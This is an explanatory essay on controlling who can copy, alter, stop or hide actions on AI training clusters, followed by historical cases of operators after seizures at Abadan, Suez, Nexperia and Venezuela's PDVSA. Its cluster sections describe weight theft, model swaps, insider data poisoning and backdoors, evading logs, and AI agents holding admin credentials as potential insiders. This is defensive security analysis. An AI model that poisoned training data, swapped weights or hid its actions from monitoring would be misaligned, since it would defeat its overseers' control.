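# Controlling personnel access to critical AI infrastructure and training clusters

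## Who can run, stop or copy a training cluster

Personnel access control means deciding which people may operate, change, copy or shut down a system, and enforcing that decision. Governments and companies apply it to oil fields, canals, nuclear weapons and payment systems, usually because these are chokepoints, places or systems that much else depends on and that nobody can quickly replace. Artificial intelligence has added a new chokepoint, the training cluster, which is the set of linked chips, network and storage on which a company trains a large AI model. A small number of companies use these clusters to build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

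A training cluster produces model weights, the long list of numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Theft is only one of the risks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the usual headings of information security to AI: confidentiality (keeping weights and data secret), integrity (preventing tampering with them) and availability (keeping the system running). Copying the weights breaches confidentiality, altering the model breaches integrity, and stopping the system breaches availability. The ability to hide these actions has no heading of its own, but it makes all of them more dangerous.

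### How a cluster works

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a company that makes software for running training clusters, describes a cluster that trained a model of 102 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in the second half of 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes (servers), each with eight Nvidia processors, for a total of 504. Sixty nodes did the training and three were spares. One network linked the processors to each other, another linked them to shared storage, and a third carried management traffic. At every training step, the nodes must combine their results before any can continue, so a single slow node delays the whole job.

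For most of the run, the system saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. A checkpoint is a copy of the model in its current state, from which training can resume after a failure. Lablup counted 523 of these saves in 55 days. Storage use grew from 450 to 963 terabytes over the same period, mainly because checkpoints piled up. The checkpoints are a security concern as well as a storage cost, because they leave a long series of copies of the model on one system. At two bytes per parameter, the model's 102 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

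This machine is small by frontier standards (Meta used up to 16,384 processors for one of its Llama 3 models), but its layout is typical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats such machines as a kind of supercomputer. Guo (2024), of NIST, divides a supercomputer into access, management, computing and data storage zones. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to these systems, including those used for AI training.

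Privileged access matters most in the management zone. It is the right to change a system's settings, permissions, records or keys, beyond ordinary use. An insider is a person with authorised access, privileged or not, who could misuse it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extends it to AI systems. That extension becomes relevant in practice once AI agents hold administrative credentials. The broader definition is more useful for deciding who gets access, because that decision comes before any betrayal.

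### Seven jobs and what each allows

The most detailed current guidance on these jobs is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it with security staff from the AI companies, for the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024. The draft grades positions by sensitivity but does not go through them task by task, so the answers in the table are inferred from how clusters work. The answers assume ordinary protections, and companies divide the work differently.

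| Job | Copy the weights | Alter the model | Stop the work | Hide the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Hard, needs a drive or tampered hardware | Unlikely | Yes, at once | Partly, as a hardware fault |
| Network engineer | If traffic travels unencrypted or a route leads out | Unlikely | Yes | Partly |
| Cluster administrator | Yes | Yes, by swapping files | Yes | Yes, unless the logs sit out of reach |
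| Administrator of identities and permissions | By granting access | By granting access | Yes, by locking others out | Yes, behind another account |
| Holder of encryption keys | Only together with the encrypted files | With a signing key | Yes, by withholding keys | Little |
| Researcher who launches runs | Often | Yes, most easily of all | Their own runs | Yes, inside the training data |
| Security staff who read the logs | Seldom | Seldom | Often, by suspending accounts | Yes |

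A technician with few software permissions can still stop everything by pulling a cable. Sabotage like this is fairly easy to hide because hardware fails often. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54. Some of Lablup's nodes slowed down without failing, often with no error code, and operators noticed only when they compared training sessions. A saboteur who slowed a machine instead of disabling it would probably have gone unnoticed for some time. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that only people with the highest clearance enter the room housing the hardware unescorted, that two of them be present at all times, and that everyone else, including equipment suppliers, be escorted continuously and logged.

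A network engineer controls the paths the weights travel. The engineer can divert a copy if the data is unencrypted, or change a setting to open a route to the outside. The draft standard therefore calls for a network with no external connection and a physical cap on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The cap is crude, but it still works after other defences have failed. At one megabyte a second, moving 200 gigabytes would take more than two days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them an excellent tool that barely hinders legitimate users, while others called them useless and harmful to ordinary work.

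The cluster administrator holds most of the powers in the table, and can read the storage, change the software on any node and decide which nodes take part. An administrator can also stop a run without it looking like sabotage. Lablup's scheduler gave a full-scale job either all 60 nodes or none, and there were only three spares, so withdrawing four nodes was enough to keep the job from restarting. Operators routinely withdrew nodes, sometimes for a confirmed fault and sometimes on a hunch.

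Administrators can also replace the file of weights with a doctored one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They recommend checksums and digital signatures at each stage, so that a substituted file will not match its record. Logging can make it harder for administrators to conceal what they do. HPCwire (2023) reported that MIT took away its administrators' unrestricted "root" accounts and had them use sudo, a tool that records each privileged command. Such records help only if the people they describe cannot edit them, so RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs in hardware.

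The administrator of identities and permissions decides which accounts exist and what each may do. Even without ever touching a node, this person can therefore acquire, or give someone else, nearly every other power in the table. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically gain access beyond what their role gave them, and the permissions system is the obvious place to get it. The administrator can also lock out everyone else and, by creating two accounts, defeat a rule that two people must approve an action, unless the rule requires proof of identity that the administrator does not control.

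Both the theft and the loss of encryption keys can harm a company. To use stolen encrypted weights, a thief also needs the key. Some keys are used to sign software and checkpoints as genuine, and anyone who holds one can make an altered model look authentic. At its strictest level, RAND recommends having no back-up method of recovering lost keys, since a thief could use it too. But without a back-up, a holder who loses or destroys a key, or refuses to use it, may deprive the company of its own model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting keys so that no single person can act alone. This stops a lone thief, but if the scheme requires every part, any one holder can block the key's use.

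The researcher who launches training runs is best placed to change a model without anyone noticing. An outsider can plant harmful text on public web pages and hope that a company trains on it, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, relies mostly on private data, so tampering there usually takes an insider. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model, told exactly how such an attack worked, still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. They also cite work by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so the number may differ for them.

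Researchers can often copy weights as well, because training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings all require direct access to them. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving that work into sealed "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code, and banning interactive coding there. These restrictions would be a heavy burden on researchers, who work by trial and error.

Security staff don't need access to the weights, but they know where the monitoring is weak. They can dismiss a valid alarm or suspend the account of a colleague who has done nothing wrong. The volume of monitoring data also makes wrongdoing easier to hide. Lablup collected about 750 kinds of measurement from each part of its cluster every 30 seconds. It built that system to find faults, and detecting theft requires different records of logins, commands, file reads and outgoing data.

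### Four questions that screening may ask

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties, before and during access. It can cover at least four different questions, and a person may pass on one and fail on another, though people speak of "passing" vetting as if it were one test.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment. Such a check can confirm that a name has a clean history without proving that the name belongs to the applicant. Remote hiring makes this problem worse.

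Reliability screening judges whether a person is fit, stable and trustworthy for a particular duty. Martin and Mercer's widely used model divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Most of these concern reliability, not politics. Government clearance investigations look into debts, drug use and patterns of mental health treatment for similar reasons. For example, a foreign intelligence service can offer money to someone deep in debt, even if that person isn't disloyal.

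Loyalty screening judges a person by allegiance to a state, a party, a ruler or an employer. Investigators who ask about foreign contacts and travel are assessing loyalty to the state. A company is equally concerned about rivals and leaks. Loyalty to the state can conflict with loyalty to the employer. For example, an engineer who reports the company's misconduct to a regulator may be serving the state at the employer's expense.

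Loyalty to a country or company is separate from loyalty to whoever currently leads it, although people who ask about the second rarely say so. An official may be devoted to a country's constitution and refuse an unlawful order from its president, just as an employee may be devoted to a company's stated mission and refuse its chief executive. Gekker and colleagues write that a thorough check should examine finances, foreign ties, criminal history, substance use, employment record and social media. They do not list allegiance to a leader. But an examiner who reads an applicant's social media for signs of foreign recruitment will also learn how the applicant votes, so the same file can be used to screen for loyalty to a leader.

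Timing limits all four. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned only after they had joined, so a check before hiring would have found nothing to object to. But known insiders are only the ones who were caught, and infiltrators who arrived with a plan may be better at staying hidden. Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive posts and every 13 months for the most sensitive, and again after a warning sign or a move to a more sensitive role. They concede that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether companies can manage without the government's help.

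### The instruments besides vetting

A need-to-know limit gives each person only the information and access that their duties require. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Letting researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult resolves part of this disagreement. However, each person who loses access still makes the remaining people harder to replace, and Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can create single points of failure.

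Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive action, each able to understand and stop it. NIST's version, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, requires only that two authorised people approve the action. NIST advises organisations to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous. The requirement to understand the action is worth adding because a second administrator who approves a script without being able to read it provides little check on it.

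Dismissing someone ends their access to a cluster only if someone also revokes their accounts and keys, and the owner loses their knowledge. Five organisations operated Lablup's cluster: a telecoms company, a model developer, Lablup itself, Nvidia and a storage supplier. At one point, loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of minutes, and no single team could explain why from its own measurements. Engineers from the different organisations found the cause only after putting their records on one timeline, and they then cut the loading time to under eight minutes. If the owner had dismissed one of those teams the week before, the fix might have taken much longer. No single employer could have vetted or dismissed everyone who mattered, because most of them worked for other organisations.

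Appointment is the power to choose who fills a post, including the posts that supervise all the others. It becomes politicised appointment when someone fills a technical or managerial post by political allegiance rather than competence. Companies have their own form of this problem. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews of that access. Under the draft standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure facilities, and in most companies the chief executive can replace either of them.

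## Operators after a seizure: Abadan, Suez and Nexperia

A government that seizes a company gains the legal power to appoint and dismiss its managers, but the staff may refuse to work for the new managers, and the plant may be unable to run without the staff. Iran faced both problems when it took over its British-run oil industry in 1951, as did Egypt when it took over the Suez Canal in 1956. In 2025 the Dutch government and a Dutch court intervened at Nexperia, a chip maker with a Chinese owner, and head office soon lost control of the company's Chinese plants.

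Staff sometimes walk out on their own initiative, as Venezuelan oil workers did in 2002. At Abadan and Suez, the old companies encouraged or ordered staff to leave because they expected a stoppage to force the new owner to negotiate. At Nexperia, the Chinese staff stayed, and head office withheld supplies and computer accounts instead.

### Abadan, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, produced and refined Iran's oil under a concession, a contract that gave it exclusive rights in return for payments to the state. The company was Britain's largest overseas asset, and its refinery at Abadan, near the Persian Gulf, was one of the largest in the world. It employed tens of thousands of Iranians. British staff held most of the senior technical posts, although the concession required the company to replace foreigners with Iranians over time. In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise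 the oil industry. Mohammad Mosaddegh became prime minister the following month, and his government set up the National Iranian Oil Company to run the industry.

Mosaddegh's government offered to keep the British technicians on as employees of the new company. Almost all of them refused, with their employer's support. British diplomats also asked friendly governments to discourage their own oil specialists from taking the vacant posts. The British expected that Iran would be unable to run the refinery and would have to agree to a settlement.

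Output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to fewer than 30,000 in 1952, but the order of events suggests that the refinery shut down because exports stopped, not because staff were missing. In June 1951 Iranian officials demanded that tanker captains sign receipts acknowledging that the oil belonged to the national company. Anglo-Iranian refused and sent its tankers away. Exports stopped within weeks, the storage tanks filled up, and the refinery shut down around the end of July, when many of the British staff were still in the country. Iran expelled the last of them in early October.

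Iran had almost no tankers. The big Western oil companies owned or chartered much of the world's fleet, and they were also the main buyers of crude oil. They boycotted Iranian oil, and Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone else who bought it, claiming the oil was still its property. In 1952 the British forced one tanker, the *Rose Mary*, into Aden, then a British colony, where a court awarded the cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Producers in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq meanwhile raised their output, so most buyers had little reason to risk buying from Iran.

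A few did take it. In 1953 the Japanese refiner Idemitsu sent its tanker *Nissho Maru* to Abadan for petrol and diesel, and the courts in Tokyo rejected Anglo-Iranian's claim to the cargo. The voyage is good evidence that Iranian staff could load a large tanker without British help, but weaker evidence that they could run the refinery, because the storage tanks at Abadan were full when the plant shut down two years earlier and the cargo may have come from that stock.

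Domestic supply is better evidence of what the Iranian staff could do. They kept enough wells, pipelines and refining equipment working to meet Iran's own needs, using a smaller refinery at Kermanshah and part of the plant at Abadan. This was a real achievement, given that the company had mostly kept them out of senior posts. But it was much easier than running the whole operation, because domestic demand was a small fraction of former output and running a few units slowly leaves more room for error than running a full refinery at capacity. How much more they could have produced was never tested, because they had no market for it.

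In 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Mosaddegh, and in 1954 a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry. Output rose quickly, but the recovery doesn't settle the question either, because the consortium brought back foreign managers, tankers and customers at the same time. The boycott and the lack of tankers would have ruined Iran's exports even if every British engineer had stayed. If the ships had kept coming, the loss of staff would probably have held output below its old level for a while, though how far below is a guess.

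### Suez, 1956

Egypt was in a stronger position than Iran because its customers had to come to it. The Suez Canal Company had its headquarters in Paris, and the British government was its largest shareholder. It ran the canal under a concession due to expire in 1968. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced in a speech that he was nationalising the company. While he was still speaking, Egyptian teams under Mahmoud Younes, an army engineer, walked into its offices and took over. The nationalisation law ordered employees to stay at their posts and threatened to imprison those who left.

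The pilots were the most important employees. Ships crossed the canal in convoys, in single file for most of the way, and a pilot boarded each one to advise the captain on steering through the narrow channel. Most were foreigners, many of them British or French. The company hired experienced ship's officers and trained them on the canal. It maintained that nobody could replace them quickly, a claim it had an obvious interest in making. But the danger was real, since one ship aground across the channel would hold up every ship behind it.

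At first Britain and France wanted the pilots to keep working, because the two governments were still negotiating with Egypt and a stoppage would have interrupted their own oil supplies. So the company kept its staff in place for seven weeks. Early in September a mission led by the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, failed to persuade Nasser to accept international control of the canal. The company then called its foreign employees out, and most of the foreign pilots left on the night of 14 September. Egypt let them go. Britain and France had also planned Operation Pile Up, in which an unusually large number of ships would arrive at about the same time. A long queue would have supported their claim that Egypt could not run an international waterway.

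Younes had used the seven weeks to look for replacements. The Egyptian pilots stayed, as did most of the Greeks. He brought in naval officers and harbour pilots, and recruited abroad in the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Western countries. Newcomers learned the route by riding with experienced pilots, and the canal authority let them pilot ships alone much sooner than the old company would have. In the meantime, the experienced pilots worked very long shifts.

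The company had predicted an early breakdown, but traffic kept moving through September and October, and the queue that Britain and France had hoped for did not form. This test lasted only about six weeks, on an emergency schedule, so it is weak evidence of whether the shortened training would have been safe over several years. The canal closed in November because the Egyptians sank ships in the channel to block it after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. A United Nations salvage team cleared the wrecks, and the canal reopened in the spring of 1957 under Egyptian management.

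Egypt also gave up money to keep the ships moving. Many British and French shipowners kept paying their canal dues to the old company, but Egypt still let their ships through. Turning them back would have caused the stoppage its opponents wanted to point to.

### Nexperia: a dispute that began with one man

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that go into nearly every car and electronic device. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. When the dispute began, production depended on plants in both Europe and China. The European plants made wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and a large plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut up many of these wafers and packaged and tested the chips.

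The first demand in the Nexperia case concerned its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. Court papers described in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) show that American officials warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if he stayed in his post.

On 30 September the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Zhang improperly transferred assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for one year, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The restriction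 on personnel changes had practical importance. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's statement on a February 2026 ruling, reports that the court found indications that Zhang had restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal.

In October 2025 the court, not the minister, suspended Zhang. Several board members had petitioned its Enterprise Chamber, which hears disputes within companies. The chamber also appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government says it had no part in this, but Wingtech doubts that the minister's action and the court's were separate. Wingtech appealed to the Supreme Court in November 2025, objecting to the state's role. It also objected that the judges had, as Just Auto reported, ruled within a day and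 without hearing Wingtech.

### Instructions, seals and wafers

China replied on 4 October by banning exports of certain finished products from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Two weeks later the managers of those plants told employees to follow instructions from Nexperia China rather than head office, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. The managers said employees could refuse any outside instruction that the Chinese company's legal representative had not authorised, even one sent through the company's own email system. Refusing would not count as a breach of work discipline, they said.

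That assurance removed the usual penalty for disobeying a superior. An employee in Dongguan now had a local boss who promised protection and a head office that could not enforce its orders there. Head office responded on 19 October that Chinese staff still had access to company systems and were still being paid, Digitimes reported.

Nexperia accused the local managers of taking the Chinese companies' corporate seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts for customer payments. In China, a stamp from a company's official seal can bind it to a contract, so whoever holds the seal can do business in its name. With the seals, new accounts and an obedient workforce, the local managers had most of what they needed to run a separate company, but they did not have their own supply of wafers.

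Head office suspended wafer shipments to Dongguan on 26 October. Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025) describes a letter in which the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told customers that the local managers had failed to meet the agreed payment terms. The Chinese side answered that it had enough stock and that the Dutch side owed it a billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *Nexperia China Says Supply Stable Through Year-End* (2025). Head office also estimated that Dongguan had several months' supply, though it had a motive to say so because it wanted to blame the Chinese managers for any missed deliveries. Head office then began selling wafers directly to customers.

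The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, which covers the dispute up to February 2026, reports that Honda halted production of some models; carmakers were the first to suffer. China eased its export ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill. Both governments had reversed or relaxed their measures within about seven weeks, but the court's measures remained, and the Chinese plants still refused to take orders from the headquarters in Nijmegen.

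### The account lockout of March 2026

Nexperia's head office disabled the office accounts of all employees in China at 7:02 p.m. on 3 March 2026, according to a letter from Nexperia China to clients reported in Caixin's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026). Staff lost access to Office 365, which they used for email and documents, and to SAP, which manufacturers use to track orders, stock and payments.

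Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* reports that the lockout disrupted the process of turning wafers supplied by customers into production orders. Head office had probably sold these wafers directly to the customers. If so, the lockout damaged the arrangement that was keeping some of the old supply chain going.

The two sides disagreed about the harm. By 6 March, three days later, the Chinese managers said they had restored most operations. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese staff had fixed any side effects within hours. Outsiders cannot check either claim, and each side was trying to reassure customers while blaming the other. But by both accounts, the plant was working again within days.

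The lockout achieved little partly because the local managers had prepared. To justify the lockout, head office said the managers had been separating their computers from the parent company's since the last quarter of 2025. It said they had created new email addresses, introduced another collaboration platform, removed hard disks from company laptops and moved more than 100 machines needed for production to a different network. So the Chinese staff had already begun to replace many of the tools that head office could switch off.

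### Two half-companies

Each side then tried to rebuild the half it had lost. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, quotes Nexperia China's top executive as saying that the company reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its Dutch wafers. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed how much it makes or how good the chips are. The general claim is plausible, though, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* also reports production on 12-inch wafers and says that the company has been testing whether Chinese suppliers' wafers meet its requirements.

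Head office added packaging and testing capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. The part of the company under Dutch control had revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3 per cent on the quarter before, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). After a year, it was earning roughly three-quarters of the undivided company's 2024 average of about $515 million a quarter.

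The split harmed both companies, as their 2025 accounts show. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its books from 1 October 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech still legally owned Nexperia, but its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of Wingtech's assets, because most of them were in Nexperia companies that Wingtech could not access. Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90 per cent in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

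By then the dispute had moved to Chinese and Dutch courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. On 2 November it forbade several Nexperia companies and managers to sell shares, assets or intellectual property, with a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for each day they disobeyed, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Nine days later the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in China. Wingtech said the fines for disobeying this order could total €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It also said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

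At the start of December 2026, the Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia were still separated. Tilger was still running the Dutch side as interim chief executive, and the court-appointed officials were looking for outside investors. Wingtech says those officials proposed a formal split in which it would keep the Chinese companies and hold a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide the company but concede that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice.

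### What decided the results

Egypt replaced the canal pilots in weeks, though they had looked like the hardest people to replace. Ships' officers work for thousands of employers around the world, and the newcomers mainly lacked knowledge of one waterway. The refinery engineers Iran needed could also be found abroad, but most worked for a few companies, nearly all of which had joined the boycott or did not want to offend those that had. How hard operators were to replace therefore depended on who employed the other qualified people as well as on how difficult the work was.

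Egypt also succeeded because it had time to replace the pilots. If the canal company had called them out on the day after Nasser's speech, Egypt would have had only the few who chose to stay, and Britain and France might well have got the queue of ships they wanted. The company waited because its backers needed the canal open, and by the time they were ready to see it fail, Younes had found replacements. Stocks of wafers gave the managers in Dongguan similar time. Iran had full storage tanks, but these gave it no extra time because it lacked customers.

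Control of buyers decided the outcome at Abadan because refiners could replace Iranian oil with Kuwaiti oil. It mattered little at Suez, where shipowners who avoided the canal had to send their ships around Africa. At Nexperia each side controlled something the other needed, wafers in Europe and packaging in China, so each could hurt the other but neither could force a settlement. Both spent the following year trying to become independent, and each step they took weakened the other side's leverage.

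In all three cases the people in physical possession kept the plant. Possession let Egypt run the canal and then block it, and it has kept Nexperia's head office from controlling the Dongguan plant despite repeated Dutch rulings. It helped Iran far less, because Iran held one of the world's largest refineries for more than two years but could sell almost nothing from it. Nexperia's head office had no one on site who would enforce its decisions, so it had to act from a distance. Cutting off accounts delayed the Chinese plants by a few days at most. Cutting off wafers was much more effective, since by the Chinese side's own account replacing them took most of a year.

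## The purge of Venezuela's state oil company

Venezuela's government already owned its oil industry when most of the people who ran it stopped work in December 2002. The state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), pumped about three million barrels a day and earned roughly half of the government's revenue. The strikers were Venezuelans who wanted to force President Hugo Chávez from office, unlike the staff at Suez, who were called out by the foreign canal company. For two months they came close to shutting the industry down. Chávez survived, dismissed about half of the workforce and had much of the oil flowing again within weeks. The long-term damage from the dismissals is harder to determine, because low investment, a fall in oil prices and American sanctions also hurt the company over the next two decades.

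### From new directors to a walkout

PDVSA had long worked more like a private oil company than a government department. Luis Vielma, its former managing director of production, said at a conference covered by Fletcher (2003), in *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle*, that the energy ministry had set policy and the company had decided how to carry it out. The president of Venezuela appointed the board, but Vielma said that directors had been chosen on merit.

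On the night of his election in December 1998, Chávez said that PDVSA's budget and operations should serve national goals rather than corporate ones. In August and October 1999 he replaced experienced directors and managers with political allies and former generals, according to OPIC's *Memorandum of Determinations* (2004). OPIC, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, was a US government agency that insured American companies against political risks abroad. Nearly 300 professionals took early retirement from PDVSA in 1999, Vielma said. *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (Fletcher, 2003) cites another former executive, Luis Pacheco, who counted five boards and six company presidents in the few years since Chávez's election.

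In February 2002 Chávez named yet another president and more new directors, and managers protested that he had chosen them for their politics. On 7 April he dismissed seven executives by name on his Sunday television programme, blowing a whistle as he did so, and sent twelve others into retirement. PDVSA employees joined the opposition's marches. On 11 April, after a march ended in deadly violence, military officers removed Chávez from power, but loyal soldiers restored him two days later. He apologised to PDVSA's employees and appointed Alí Rodríguez, then head of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, to run the company.

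The law let Chávez choose the board of PDVSA, a state company, and its managers had no right to choose their own superiors. Their complaint about competence was reasonable, but by joining a campaign to remove an elected president, they gave him a reason to judge the whole workforce by loyalty.

### How the strike stopped the oil

Business and union leaders began a general strike on 2 December 2002, and PDVSA's employees declared their support the next day. The strikers demanded that Chávez resign or face a recall vote on ending his term early. Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, said that by the second week 90 to 95 per cent of PDVSA's employees were on strike (Marine Link, *Intertanko Expresses Concern For Situation in Venezuela*, 2002).

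Accounts of the low point in output differ widely. *State Oil Company Reports Recovery One Year On* (Márquez, 2003) gives 25,000 barrels a day for the worst days of December. Former executives put output at 340,000 barrels a day on 10 January, half of it from private licensees. Senator Dick Lugar's *Driving the Future of Energy Security* describes a much smaller fall, from 2.9 million to 1.5 million, though the 1.5 million may be an average over a longer period.

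Halting shipping was the quickest way to stop the oil. Harbour pilots, tug crews and the crews of PDVSA's own tankers joined the strike, so most cargoes could not leave. As at Abadan, production has to stop once the storage tanks are full. Crews also stopped unloading fuel for the home market, which left three million vehicles without petrol, according to Márquez. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oil factor could be tipping point in Venezuela* explains that the strike also threatened the electricity supply, because the power industry relied heavily on gas and cutting oil production also cut the gas supply.

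The government sent in soldiers and former employees. Few of the soldiers knew how to berth a large tanker or run an automated refinery, and Intertanko reported several dockings under apparently unsafe conditions. Unlike Egypt at Suez, which had weeks to prepare, Rodríguez had to find replacements after the ships had already stopped.

### The contractor that ran the computers

PDVSA could not produce even a simple invoice during the worst of the strike, because it did not run its own computers. At the end of 1996 it had agreed to move its information-technology staff into INTESA, a joint venture owned 60 per cent by an American technology contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), and 40 per cent by PDVSA. INTESA's employees managed PDVSA's networks, applications and SAP, its business-records software. Four-fifths of them still worked inside PDVSA's buildings, and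 PDVSA provided 95 per cent of INTESA's revenue.

By December 2002 PDVSA was trying to get rid of INTESA. It had let the service contract expire in June, and in October it threatened to invoke the national interest if SAIC refused its price for the shares. INTESA kept working under interim terms. On 29 November, with the strike approaching, the two companies agreed on a contingency plan under which INTESA would maintain critical systems, partly by remote access.

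Rodríguez abandoned that plan on 11 December. He ordered INTESA to deactivate every remote access code and to restore none without his personal authorisation, but demanded that it continue its support on site. The order alarmed PDVSA's own computer managers. One of them, Carlos Martínez, collected examples of the harm to try to change Rodríguez's mind. The managers also asked Rodríguez to let in a small group of INTESA employees they had approved in advance. He refused and had the telephone lines for remote access disconnected. Meanwhile, soldiers and PDVSA guards kept INTESA's employees out of the buildings, so they could not do the work on site either. PDVSA operated by hand until it could restore its systems.

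In January more than 1,000 INTESA employees signed a resolution to stop work, citing the loss of access and intimidation by soldiers. A week later Chávez announced that about 100 of their colleagues had joined a military operation to return the systems to PDVSA's control. PDVSA needed these employees because they knew how the network fit together, which soldiers could not learn from passwords alone. By June 2003 PDVSA had taken over INTESA's work or given it to other contractors.

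Chávez justified the takeover by saying that INTESA had begun shutting down PDVSA's networks by remote control. In the Los Angeles Times article *Venezuela's Chavez Says He's Gaining Over Foes*, he accuses INTESA of joining a campaign of sabotage. OPIC had to consider that charge when SAIC claimed on its insurance, because the policy excluded losses the investor had provoked. After reviewing hundreds of pages of letters, emails and technical logs, OPIC found no evidence of sabotage or espionage by INTESA. One PDVSA manager had written that INTESA's technical staff had always supported the company.

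OPIC paid SAIC $6 million after ruling that Venezuela had expropriated its investment, according to Lorenzetti in *PDVSA seeks arbitration to settle INTESA expropriation dispute*. PDVSA wanted an independent arbitrator, arguing that the White House could put political pressure on OPIC. The objection has some merit because OPIC belonged to a government on bad terms with Chávez and much of its evidence came from SAIC and INTESA, although OPIC would have saved money by finding sabotage. A saboteur is also unlikely to have recorded the act in a daily log. The ruling therefore establishes that the Venezuelan government never proved its case, but it does not prove INTESA's innocence.

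Somebody did tamper with PDVSA's equipment. Tofino Security's *Sample ICS Security Incident* describes how sabotage of the tanker-loading control systems at a terminal in eastern Venezuela stopped loading for eight hours, but this incident doesn't implicate INTESA.

Rodríguez did not know which administrators he could trust, and he had little time to find out. Cutting everyone off protected PDVSA from remote sabotage, but it also caused much of the damage a saboteur would have wanted. Limiting access to the small approved group would have been better, especially with a PDVSA engineer watching each session. Rodríguez had no substitute systems, unlike Nexperia's Chinese managers, who later coped with a lockout because they had built theirs beforehand.

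PDVSA remained nearly as dependent on its computer systems after bringing the work in-house. In December 2025 a virus erased information on the company's computers, and managers told employees not to turn them on, according to Argus' *PdV says cyber attacks contained* (2025). Production continued, but sources inside the company told Marine Link that cargo deliveries had stopped and that employees were recording operations on paper.

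### Who lost their jobs

The dismissals started with managers and grew quickly. PDVSA had fired about 800 people by 10 January 2003 and some 2,000 by 20 January. The total was as high as 12,000 in mid-February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike* gives about 16,000 in March, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Left turn* gives 17,000 in April. Rodríguez used 18,000 in May, and OPIC used the same figure a year later. BNamericas' *Minister* gives 20,000. Most of these differences probably come from the dates of the counts.

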